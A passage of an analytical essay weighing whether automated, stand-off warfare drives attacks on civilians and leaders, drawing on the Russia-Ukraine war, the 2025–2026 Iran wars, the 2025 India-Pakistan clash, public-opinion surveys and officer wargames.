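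About two-thirds of the victims were men, compared with 50–55% of the victims of other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors suggest that pilots may assume men are soldiers. That could explain some attacks as careless rather than deliberate, but not those on ambulances or on women in their gardens.

For *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, interviewed 91 people from the area and worked out where 124 of the published drone videos had been filmed. It concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, with the primary purpose of spreading terror. It also classed posting the videos as the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity.

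Five months later the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported that units under a centralised command were using the same methods along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions. It added the crime against humanity of forcible transfer to its findings because it found a coordinated policy to drive civilians out. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions or give it access to occupied territory, so the Commission could not determine whether Ukrainian drones attack civilians there, as Russia alleges.

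Posts on Russian Telegram channels linked to the drone units offer some evidence of motive. In July 2024 one writer warned that any movement in a "red zone" was a target. In May 2025 another promised to dismantle Kherson "brick by brick". Both apparently wanted the place emptied, and neither mentioned a shortage of soldiers to attack.

### Cities, power stations and refineries

Russia began its first campaign against Ukraine's power grid on 10 October 2022. By mid-February the strikes had killed at least 116 civilians, according to OHCHR's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine from 24 February 2022 to 15 February 2023* (2023). Ukraine had just driven the Russian army out of most of Kharkiv region, and Russia was about to abandon Kherson city, so the timing fits the idea that governments turn on civilians out of desperation.

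Desperation is a poorer explanation for what happened in 2025. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) describes a massive increase in Russia's use of long-range weapons from June. Russia's army was slowly gaining ground at the time, but its supply of drones had grown. Ukraine's air force counted about 11,000 Russian long-range drones in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025, including decoys.

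By January 2026 Ukraine had lost more than half of its pre-war generating capacity. It could produce 11 gigawatts, while winter demand peaked at 18. Russia also attacked the plants that supply district heating, and more than 1,100 apartment blocks in Kyiv had no central heating for the rest of the coldest winter of the war. Power stations are dual-use targets, but it is much harder to find a military reason for cutting off the heating in apartment blocks.

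In October 2026 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine classed Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure as both a war crime and a crime against humanity (*Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure*, 2026). According to h.ua's *Комісія ООН назвала удари Росії по енергетиці України воєнними злочинами* (2026), the Commission concluded that the strikes followed a state policy of depriving people of heat and power, and held President Vladimir Putin and three senior defence officials responsible. The Commission also cited an open threat of punishment from August, in which Russia's defence ministry promised more strikes and told Ukrainians that they would freeze in winter.

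The attacks have continued into this winter. In the first days of December, Russia sent drones at Kyiv in daylight for three days, in what UN monitors called some of the most intense strikes there since 2022 (Vivdych, *Three days of daylight drones*, 2026). The UN counted at least 33 people killed in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia over three days (LB.ua, *ООН*, 2026).

Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian energy, by contrast, have mainly hit oil and gas facilities, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *HI statement on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas*. These strikes reduce the Russian army's fuel and funding. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and hit bombers that Russia uses to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. A month later drones struck an air-defence factory in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and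 killed three people. This campaign is close to what Pape would recommend for fighting an army that depends on fuel and machines.

These attacks kill civilians too. Russian authorities say that Ukrainian attacks killed 253 civilians inside Russia in 2025, about 21 a month, and 59 people there in October 2026 alone. UN monitors have not been able to verify these figures, but if they are even roughly right, the danger to civilians has grown on both sides as each acquired more long-range weapons. Ukrainian forces have also hit the electricity supply in occupied territory.

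### Assassinations by both sides

Russia tried to remove Ukraine's government at the start of the invasion, when airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. Ukrainian officials reported several plots to kill Zelensky in the following weeks. In May 2024 Ukraine arrested two colonels from the service that guards its leaders and accused them of helping Russia plan Zelensky's murder. In July 2025 a gunman in Kyiv shot dead Ivan Voronych, a colonel in Ukraine's security service, and Ukraine blamed Russian intelligence.

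Ukraine has killed more prominent people, though none as senior as a head of state. In August 2022 a car bomb near Moscow killed Darya Dugina, a nationalist commentator. Ukraine denied involvement, but American intelligence agencies believed parts of its government had authorised it. In December 2024 a bomb hidden in a scooter killed General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's chemical and nuclear defence troops. Ukrainian security officials said their service was responsible. Russia has also blamed Ukraine for car bombs that killed two more generals in 2025.

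These killings are weak evidence that automation drives attacks on leaders. They began when the front was still full of infantry, and Ukraine has never lacked Russian soldiers to kill. The attackers mostly used guns and hidden bombs, which require agents close to the victim. Apart from Dugina, the dead named here were serving officers, not the politicians who decide whether to continue the war.

### Testing the timing

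The worst period for civilians came before automation, so Russian attacks on them evidently did not depend on machines replacing soldiers at the front. In the first two years of the invasion, UN monitors recorded 155 summary executions of civilians. Russian troops also shot at many families trying to escape by car, often in the first weeks around Kyiv and Chernihiv. *Protection of civilians*, by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, attributes most of the casualties near the front to artillery, rockets and aerial bombs.

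The claim could still explain the rise since 2023, which followed the spread of drones quite closely. But drone production, drone range and the length of the stalemate all grew in the same years. Ukraine's defence ministry bought thousands of FPV drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Short-range drones could at first reach about 10 kilometres from the front and by spring 2025 about 30, which put many more towns within range.

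The Dnipro front helps separate some of these causes. It had been largely static since November 2022, but the systematic drone attacks on civilians started about 20 months later, in July 2024, so stalemate alone can't explain them. Inaccuracy can't explain them either, because a pilot able to hit the roof vent of a moving bus could also avoid the bus. The arrival of large numbers of cheap, accurate drones fits the timing much better.

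Kherson is the best evidence in this war that automation pushes fighting toward civilians. The Dnipro River keeps the infantry apart, so the two sides fight mostly with drones and artillery, and this is where drone pilots have hunted civilians most. If soldiers were easier to reach, the pilots might use more of their explosives on them. But Kherson also had tens of thousands of residents living within a few kilometres of Russian positions, while many towns near the front in Donetsk region had largely emptied. Russia also claims to have annexed Kherson region, so it may want the land without its current residents. Annexation cannot be the only motive, because the same units attack people in Mykolaiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, which Russia has not formally annexed.

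The difference between the two sides also fits the claim, but it already existed in 2022, when both fronts were full of people. Russia attacks civilians more, and it faces the army with fewer soldiers to hit. As Severini points out, Ukraine has turned to robots because it is short of people, while Russia has more than three times its population and can send more men. Ukraine has plenty of Russian infantry in front of it and concentrates on killing soldiers and cutting off their supplies. It also depends on Western governments that would object if it started bombing apartment blocks.

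A local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, provided a little more evidence in autumn 2026. While it lasted, UN monitors documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, although mines still caused some. Russian commanders can apparently stop the drone attacks when they choose, which makes undisciplined pilots a less likely explanation. The ceasefire can't show whether attacks would ease if soldiers returned to the front, because it stopped the fighting altogether.

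Researchers could test the claim better by comparing sections of the front month by month. For each section, they would need the number of infantry on each side, the number of drones each side flew and the number of civilians living within range. If pilots attacked more civilians where there were fewer soldiers, with drone flights and civilian population held constant, that would be much better evidence for the claim than the national totals.

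### Whether Ukrainians became readier to concede

Even if automation pushed Russia towards attacking civilians, the attacks would work as coercion only if they changed Ukrainians' minds. In October 2022, two weeks after the first strikes on the grid, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians what to do if the shelling of cities continued. About 86% wanted to keep fighting, and 10% wanted to negotiate to stop the shelling, even if that meant making concessions.

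Political scientists Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon had tested the same thing with an experiment that July. They showed 1,160 Ukrainians pairs of imaginary war strategies that differed in how many soldiers and civilians would die, the risk of a nuclear strike, how much land Ukraine would keep and whether Russia would control its government. Respondents strongly preferred strategies that kept the country independent and its territory intact, and the prospect of saving lives did little to make them accept concessions. In Fearon's terms, they valued the stake so highly that even large losses left little room for a deal. But they answered five months into the war, and the deaths they were asked about were hypothetical.

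The share of Ukrainians willing to give up some territory for peace did later rise, from 10% in May 2023 to 38% in December 2024, according to the Kyiv institute. Most of this change came after Ukraine's failed counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 and before Russia's long-range attacks multiplied in June 2025. In the autumn of 2025, after months of much heavier bombing, the share was still about 38%. Disappointment with events at the front therefore explains the shift at least as well as fear of the bombing does, as Pape's theory would predict.

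Gallup's polls showed a larger shift. The share of Ukrainians who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73% in 2022 to 24% in July 2025, when 69% wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. But in January 2026, with much of Kyiv dark and cold, 52% of respondents to a poll by the Kyiv institute rejected outright the idea of handing over all of Donbas, the eastern region that Russia was demanding, in return for Western security guarantees. About 40% would have accepted.

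None of these polls reached people living under occupation, and they left out most refugees abroad, so people who had fled the bombing are underrepresented. National trends also cannot separate the effect of the attacks from that of mobilisation, lost territory or doubts about American aid. At most, the polls show that three winters without reliable heat and light had not produced a majority for accepting Russia's main territorial demand.

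## Wars fought at a distance: Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan

Israel and Iran are about 1,000 kilometres apart, with other countries in between. They went to war in June 2025 and again in February 2026, when the United States fought beside Israel from the first day. In both wars they used aircraft, missiles and drones. India and Pakistan share a border, but they too fought mostly from a distance in May 2025. Gartzke's prediction about two robot armies is most plausible in stand-off wars like these.

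Soldiers who never meet the enemy on the ground still live in barracks and work at air bases, where missiles can reach them. The governor of one Iranian province said that 30 of the 31 people who died there on the first day of the June 2025 war were soldiers. These wars therefore show what states attack when their armies are not in contact, but a war with no soldiers to attack would be a stronger test of whether automation pushes states toward targeting civilians and leaders.

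### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel opened the war on 13 June by attacking nuclear sites, air defences and the men who ran Iran's armed forces. It killed the chief of the general staff, Mohammad Bagheri, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami. The Guards control Iran's missiles, and one strike on an underground command centre killed most of the leaders of their aerospace force, who were meeting there. Iran appointed Ali Shadmani to replace another dead commander, and Israel killed Shadmani within days.

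Israel also said it had killed nine nuclear scientists, and regional sources put the number at 14. Most were probably civilians under the law of armed conflict, like the engineers in a drone factory, which would make this a deliberate but very narrow attack on civilians. Its purpose was denial, since a bomb programme needs people who know how to build a bomb. The killings resemble what Kallenborn expects in robot wars, where experts are harder to replace than hardware. But assassins had been killing Iranian nuclear scientists since at least 2010, so the tactic did not begin with stand-off war.

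Much of the bombing targeted machines. Israel said it destroyed more than 200 missile launchers and 120 air-defence launchers. The missile launchers were an obvious target because they could fire at Israeli cities. Israeli aircraft also hit fuel depots, the state broadcaster and Evin prison in Tehran. Iranian officials reported more than 70 deaths at the prison, and Human Rights Watch called that strike an apparent war crime.

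Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones at Israel. One missile killed nine people in Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv, and others hit a refinery in Haifa and a hospital in Beersheba. Missiles also struck five Israeli military bases. Israel's military censors kept those strikes out of the news, but researchers at Oregon State University later identified them using satellite radar.

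The table gives Israel's official count of its dead and, for Iran, the count by HRANA, an Iranian human rights group based in the United States.

| Killed in | Civilians | Military | Not identified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 436 | 435 | 319 | 1,190 |
| Israel | 32 | 1 (off duty) | 0 | 33 |

Civilians made up between 37% and 63% of the dead in Iran, depending on how many of the unidentified dead were civilians. In Israel nearly all of the dead were civilians, but that alone does not prove that Iran was aiming at them, because many Iranian missiles can miss a base by hundreds of metres and Israeli soldiers had shelters. Firing such missiles at a headquarters in the middle of Tel Aviv was still indiscriminate at best. Iran also fitted some of them with cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

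The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran replied by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

### Khamenei and his successor

Israel wanted to kill Ali Khamenei during that war. American officials said President Trump opposed the idea, and Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said afterwards that the opportunity had never come. The opening strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Khamenei in his Tehran compound, and other strikes that day killed Iran's defence minister and the new head of the Revolutionary Guards. Israel and the United States have killed about 40 senior officials in all.

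The order of events in the two wars gives Gartzke some support. In June 2025 the United States attacked equipment, and Iran did not give up its nuclear programme. Early in 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed Trump to attack the leadership, and Trump agreed, announcing that he wanted regime change. The United States may therefore have turned to attacking leaders because destroying machines had failed. Israeli policy fits this pattern less well, because Israel attacked commanders in the first hours of the first war, before it could know whether destroying launchers would be enough.

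An interim council took over the day after Khamenei's death, and on 8 March his son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Trump said the February strikes had also seriously wounded Mojtaba, according to Euronews' *Trump says Mojtaba Khamenei still alive but 'very seriously wounded'* (2026). In the war's third week, analysts saw little sign of defections from the armed forces. Iran had prepared to fight with scattered units that did not depend on orders from Tehran, a good defence against decapitation.

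Such a defence makes it harder for politicians to restrain their own forces. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised for strikes on neighbouring countries, blamed miscommunication in the ranks and promised to stop unless the United States attacked from those countries. The strikes continued. Abrahms and Mierau found that militant groups had similar trouble controlling their members after losing their leaders, but in Iran the Guards' new commander may simply have disagreed with the president.

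The attacks also hit people who might have negotiated. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, who ran Iran's national security council and had publicly ruled out talks. On 1 April an air strike on the home of Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister, seriously injured him and killed his wife. Iranian officials said Kharazi had been arranging a possible meeting with the American vice-president, JD Vance.

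Iran may be trying to kill American leaders in return. Mojtaba Khamenei has vowed revenge for his father, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). A memo to the US secretary of state in October warned that Iranian plots against American officials had reached "advanced stages", and in November the treasury secretary moved into military housing. Iran denies the plots, and the White House said there was no credible threat to the homeland. If the plots are real, they fit Gartzke's expectation that the weaker side will attack leaders, but revenge would explain them even if Iran had American infantry to fight.

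### Gulf cities, tankers and data centres

Iran answered the February attack within hours by firing at Israel and at American bases. Some of its earliest targets were missile-warning radars. Iran had soldiers within reach. Its attacks had killed seven American service members by 8 March, and a strike on a Saudi air base on 27 March injured at least 15 more and damaged several refuelling aircraft.

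Iran attacked its neighbours' civilian economies. In the first week, missiles and drones hit Kuwait's airport, the capitals of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Saudi oil refinery and gas plants in Qatar. Drones also struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. Banks and payment companies that rented computing there reported outages. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was connected with the centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. Such support would make the centres dual-use targets, but Iran offered no evidence that these buildings served the American military.

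The attacks on shipping did the most economic damage. By mid-November, maritime security agencies had recorded 136 incidents in the region, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, was about 65% below its pre-war level. The resulting disruption to oil supplies was the largest on record. Many of the sailors at risk came from India, which was not at war with anyone in the Gulf.

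Iran's conduct is the closest match so far to Gartzke's list of what a weaker side will attack, but that doesn't show that an absence of soldiers caused it. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq fought a trench war with huge armies, and they still attacked more than 400 merchant ships and fired missiles at each other's cities. (The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was wrong to say in October 2026 that no state had openly targeted civilian ships and sailors since 1945.) Iran can threaten the Strait of Hormuz because the strait runs along its coast, whether or not its armies are fighting.

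Iran hurt American voters without killing them by raising the price of fuel. Most Americans opposed the war. On 8 October Trump said the United States would not resume its strikes before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it carried out some small ones the day before the vote. The Republicans then lost Congress, and many observers partly blamed the war's economic effects. Gartzke writes mostly about killing as the way to pressure a government that is losing only machines, but a fuel shortage seems to have put a good deal of pressure on the American government.

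Threatening an enemy's allies can make them want to leave a war, but it can also bring them into it. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain all attacked Iran after it struck their territory, and they reportedly urged Trump in March to keep fighting.

Machines have been expensive to lose in this war, too. An Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000 or less, while the interceptors that shoot it down can cost $3 million, according to Commonweal, an American magazine. The war had cost the Pentagon $48.3 billion by November, which is only around 5% of a year's American defence spending, but interceptors take a long time to replace. In August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the war as draining American stockpiles and political support. Global Security Review expects robotic wars to shift public debate from casualties to material losses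 like these. If that is right, destroying machines will put more pressure on governments than Gartzke assumes, at least when the machines are scarce.

### Threats against power stations

The United States and Israel widened their targets in roughly the order Gartzke predicts for the winner of a machine war. American commanders reported striking more than 8,000 military targets in the first three weeks. When American aircraft bombed Kharg Island, which handles 90% of Iran's oil exports, they hit military sites but spared the oil terminal. Trump cited "reasons of decency". When the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed, he threatened to destroy Iran's power stations unless it opened the strait within 48 hours, and later added oil wells and possibly desalination plants to the threat. On 2 April, the 34th day of the war, American strikes destroyed a bridge near Tehran, above parks where families had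 gathered for a holiday. The strikes reportedly killed eight people and wounded 95.

Israel had attacked Iran's energy industry sooner. Its aircraft burned fuel depots around Tehran in the second week of the war and struck the South Pars gas field on 18 March. By early April, Israel said it had stopped 85% of Iran's petrochemical exports.

Pape would explain the same sequence differently. Iran's missile launches fell from 480 on the first day to 40 within two weeks, but a leaked American intelligence report concluded in April that it still had 70% of its missiles and launchers. Iran may have refused to give in because the attackers had not yet destroyed enough of its weapons, rather than because destroying weapons cannot coerce a country. The war so far fits both explanations.

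Iran's ability to retaliate may have protected some civilian targets. It often retaliated against similar targets. After the attack on the South Pars gas field, it hit Qatar's main gas plant, and after an American strike on the nuclear site at Natanz, it fired at Dimona, the town beside Israel's nuclear research centre. When Trump threatened power stations, Iran threatened the plants that supply much of the Gulf's drinking water. Trump postponed his deadline the next day. He said that negotiations had begun, which Iran denied, so outsiders cannot be sure that the threat deterred him. If it did, this was the kind of restraint Schelling expected, except that the people at risk lived in countries that were American allies.

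Trump's threat against Iranian civilians led to a pause in the fighting but no settlement. On 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Hours later both sides accepted a two-week ceasefire, and Iran agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait again after Israel bombed Lebanon the next day. In July, when a later truce collapsed, American aircraft hit more than 170 military targets and Washington again considered attacking civilian infrastructure, according to The Week's *Strait of Hormuz standoff* (2026).

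### What Iran conceded

In June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. According to Iran's account of the draft, Iran would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and would dilute its highly enriched uranium inside the country. These terms differed little from Iran's position before the war. It had long denied wanting a bomb, and it had been willing to dilute or export the uranium in return for sanctions relief and protection from attack.

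Mojtaba Khamenei reluctantly let the agreement go ahead. In a statement carried by Iran Herald's *Future negotiations not mean acceptance of enemy's position*, he said, "I, as a matter of principle, held a different view". He relented because Pezeshkian promised to protect Iran's rights and its allies. The Jerusalem Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei* also reports that he insisted Iran would not submit to American demands. A leader may well say this while making concessions, so what Iran did next is better evidence than his statements.

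Iran's demands had grown by July. Its negotiators wanted international recognition of Iranian control over the Strait of Hormuz and planned to charge ships a toll, while the nuclear talks had made no progress, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The memorandum allowed 60 days to reach a final deal, but that period ended on 17 August with no deal in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). In late October, Iran rejected another peace plan and called its nuclear policy unchangeable.

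American aims changed more than Iranian ones. Trump started the war to replace the regime, and by summer he was negotiating with it over uranium and shipping. This outcome fits Horowitz and Reiter's finding that air power rarely achieves a change of leadership. Here the attackers did kill the leader, but they failed to get a successor with different aims.

In early December the war is in a lull. American warships are blockading Iran's ports, Iran is attacking merchant ships, and Trump has said he may resume the strikes if there is no lasting agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned in Iran International's *Araghchi tells Tucker Carlson war could erupt 'at any moment'* (2026) that the fighting could restart, but said a settlement was possible if Trump's only aim was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

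The blockade gives Washington a way to coerce Iran without occupying it or bombing its cities. The head of the CIA predicts that Iran's oil revenue will dry up by the end of December. Among the experts interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*, Dalga Khatinoglu considers the blockade highly effective, but Rajat Ganguly doubts that it has weakened Iran enough and suspects that Iran has used the lull to rearm. The blockade still hurts civilians, because oil money also pays for imports and public salaries, but it does so slowly and leaves time for bargaining.

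### Maven and the school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, a strike on a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. In the same 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

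The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. According to press reports citing American officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

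A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Commonweal warns that human approval could become a rubber stamp at such speeds, but that depends on how many people check the targets and how long they take. Ten minutes per target would take about 167 hours, or seven people on duty at all times. If it took four hours to compare old records with recent images and find out who now used a building, the same list would need 167 people on duty at all times. Staff could do some of this work before a war, and an army that plans to strike quickly has little excuse not to.

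Striking targets faster leads to more mistakes a day, even if the software errs no more often per target than a human analyst would. With an error rate of 1%, an air force that strikes 50 targets a day makes one mistake every two days, while one that strikes 1,000 makes ten a day. The faster air force also has less time to learn from one mistake before making the next.

Nothing published so far suggests that American planners knew they were attacking a school. The deaths therefore count as incidental harm, not civilian victimization, unless an investigation finds that commanders ignored warnings so clear that the strike was effectively indiscriminate. Gartzke's argument does not explain the deaths, because an air force can make this kind of mistake even against an enemy with a million soldiers in the field. If AI contributed, it did so by helping to produce targets faster than people could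 check them.

### Four days between India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus river's waters, which put pressure on Pakistan's farms without military force.

Early on 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites that it said belonged to armed groups, and stressed that it had hit no military facilities. Pakistan said the strikes killed 31 civilians. One target was a base of Jaish-e-Mohammed, whose leader, Masood Azhar, said ten members of his family had died.

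Both sides then sent drones in large numbers. India said that Pakistan flew 300 to 400 of them at 36 places in one night, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones by 9 May. Some were probably meant to make air defences reveal themselves, while others dived onto radars. On 10 May the two air forces fired missiles at each other's bases, and a ceasefire took effect that afternoon.

India first struck buildings that it associated with terrorism, and the fighting then shifted to radars and air bases, rather than toward civilians and leaders as the claim predicts. Neither government tried to kill the other's leaders or set out to bomb its cities. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths and India at least 21. Artillery, rather than newer weapons, killed most of the Indian civilians, in fire across the line that divides Kashmir, where the two armies face each other at close range.

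The drones may have made escalation easier to control, because each side could attack without risking pilots and then say it had retaliated. But they may also have led the two countries to strike air bases within three days. The fighting stopped too soon to know whether another month of losing drones would have pushed either government to attack cities.

### Why the targets differed

| | Israel and Iran, June 2025 | United States, Israel and Iran, 2026 | India and Pakistan, May 2025 |
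|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Destroy nuclear and missile programmes | At first a new regime, later a nuclear deal and an open strait | Punish armed groups and deter more attacks |
| Nuclear weapons | Israel, undeclared | United States and Israel | Both sides |
| Attacks on state leaders | Commanders and some politicians | Supreme leader, ministers and commanders | None known |
| Attacks on energy and industry | Some, by both sides | Many, by both sides | One disputed report of damage to a dam |
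| Length | 12 days | More than nine months, with pauses | Four days |

Different aims explain much of this. A government that wants to replace another country's regime has reason to kill its leaders. India wanted Pakistan's existing government to act against armed groups, so killing its leaders would have removed the people whose cooperation India needed. India could also call its strikes a success once it had hit the nine sites, but the United States could not claim success in Iran while the same regime held power and the strait remained closed.

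Nuclear weapons probably restrained India and Pakistan as well. Iran could not respond to the killing of its leader with a nuclear strike, but Pakistan could have if India had killed its leader. But nuclear weapons alone cannot explain why a war spares civilians, since Iran fired missiles into Israeli cities even though Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

Military options differed too. Israel had shown that it could find Iranian leaders and fly over Tehran. India faced much stronger air defences and lost several aircraft on the first night. Iran had few ways to hurt the United States at home, but it could reach the Gulf's oil and the ships that carry it. All three wars involved automation, so automation alone cannot explain why only two led to attacks on leaders.

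Three wars are also too few to tell us much about how often such attacks will happen. If these were a random sample of stand-off wars, attacks on state leaders in two of the three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The wars are not independent either, because the second war with Iran grew out of the first.

Lebanon allows a more useful comparison, because Israel fought there with ground troops while bombing Iran from a distance. Even with troops on the ground, Israel bombed Lebanese cities. On 8 April, Israeli strikes across Lebanon killed at least 357 people, 92 of them in Beirut. Israel said it was attacking Hezbollah command centres, while local observers said the strikes were not targeted. Lebanon's health ministry has counted 4,386 deaths in the war, including fighters. Counts for Iran, which has roughly fifteen times as many people, range from 3,375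 to 7,650.

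## Experiments with citizens, officers and language models

The wars in Iran and Lebanon differed in many ways besides whether ground troops took part, but experiments can isolate a single difference, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew. If the claim is right, people who have lost only machines should be more willing to attack civilians or leaders than people who have lost soldiers.

### Iranian civilians and American soldiers

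Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945, in an imaginary war with Iran. Respondents read a mock news story (summarised in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*). In the story, the United States imposes severe sanctions after catching Iran breaking a nuclear agreement. Iran then attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 military personnel, the number of people killed at Pearl Harbor. The president can fight on to Tehran, which might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

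Different respondents read different versions of the scenario. About 56% preferred a nuclear bomb to the ground war when the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% did when it would kill two million, or 100 civilians for every American soldier saved. Even at two million deaths, 60% said they would approve if the president dropped the bomb anyway, according to Stanford News (2017).

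These numbers are alarming, but they are stronger evidence against the claim about automation than for it. The story gives people two motives, saving 20,000 of their own soldiers and avenging 2,403 deaths, and automation would weaken both.

One version of the survey comes close to testing this. Its alternative to the bomb was a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a religious figure without political power. No more Americans would have died under the deal, and support for killing 100,000 civilians fell to about 40%. So some Americans would bomb a city to win outright even when it would not save any soldiers. But in this version the deal brought a quick peace as well as safety for the troops, and the losing side in a war fought by robots may not offer a deal.

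The size of the majority also depends on what people hear before they answer. A scholar who repeated the experiment with a co-author reports in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians? Nope* (2019) that adding legal cues reversed the result for saturation bombing, in which aircraft destroy a whole area with conventional bombs. The scholar argues that support would be much lower in a real crisis than in a survey, because generals and human rights groups would bring up the Geneva Conventions. Politicians who wanted the bombing would make their case too. Still, the reversal weakens Sagan and Valentino's conclusion, quoted in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president at war.

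Other surveys test whether drones make people more willing to use force. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), cites several studies, including James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke's book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), as evidence that Americans support sending drones more readily than crewed aircraft. The RAND dissertation on robots and war found no such difference among Russians, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Support for sending drones is also weak evidence of which targets people would want them to hit.

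### Officers who lose a drone

Lin-Greenberg tested whether military planners respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a missile from the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring ally. Four teams were told that the plane was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft and all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

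All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The sample is tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain the split. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless of what they lost, the chance that those three were exactly the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

The teams that lost people still chose military targets. One wanted to hit a single missile site, another picked military hangars because few people were likely to be inside, and the third would have attacked forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. No team proposed bombing a city or killing Katunia's leaders.

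The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. One team also threatened economic sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft systems from the border. Nothing else in the drone games resembled pressure on civilians, and threatening sanctions is very different from bombing them.

The discussions support Gartzke's starting point, that losing machines hurts too little to change much. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and another joked about sending Katunia a bill. But the players decided the loss was not worth a war, and they did not look for a target whose destruction would hurt more.

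Russia behaved much the same way in 2015. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The loss of a crewed aircraft led Russia to attack its opponent's partners, whereas Gartzke expects such attacks from a side that cannot reach enemy soldiers.

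Players in these games lost only one aircraft, however, whereas Gartzke is writing about governments that have lost an army of machines and still disagree about who should give way. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with a small fleet. His players also had crewed aircraft to protect, and some wanted to respond to the drone's loss to deter Katunia from shooting at the crewed aircraft next. Because of their training in the law of war, the players may have ruled out some targets without discussing them.

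A larger follow-up survey of 158 American officers produced the same pattern. Officers favoured milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed plane, even when rescuers saved the pilot. However, the most violent of the five responses they could choose from was an airstrike on the missile site that had fired, so they had no option to attack a city.

Drones could still endanger civilians by making clashes more common. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected a mild response. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he now argues that drones lead to more frequent but less intense confrontations. If drones doubled the number of clashes, civilians would be safer only if each clash were less than half as likely to spread to cities.

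RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which autonomous systems played a much larger part. Their speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. Handing more decisions to machines makes a crisis harder to stop, which may frighten the other side without bombing a city. Gartzke says little about this option. But RAND's findings do not address the choice between targeting soldiers, civilians and leaders. Without a matching game between crewed forces, they also cannot show what automation changed.

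### What language models choose to attack

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play far more war games than officers have time for. Armed forces have also begun testing them for planning, so the models' tendencies could matter in a real war.

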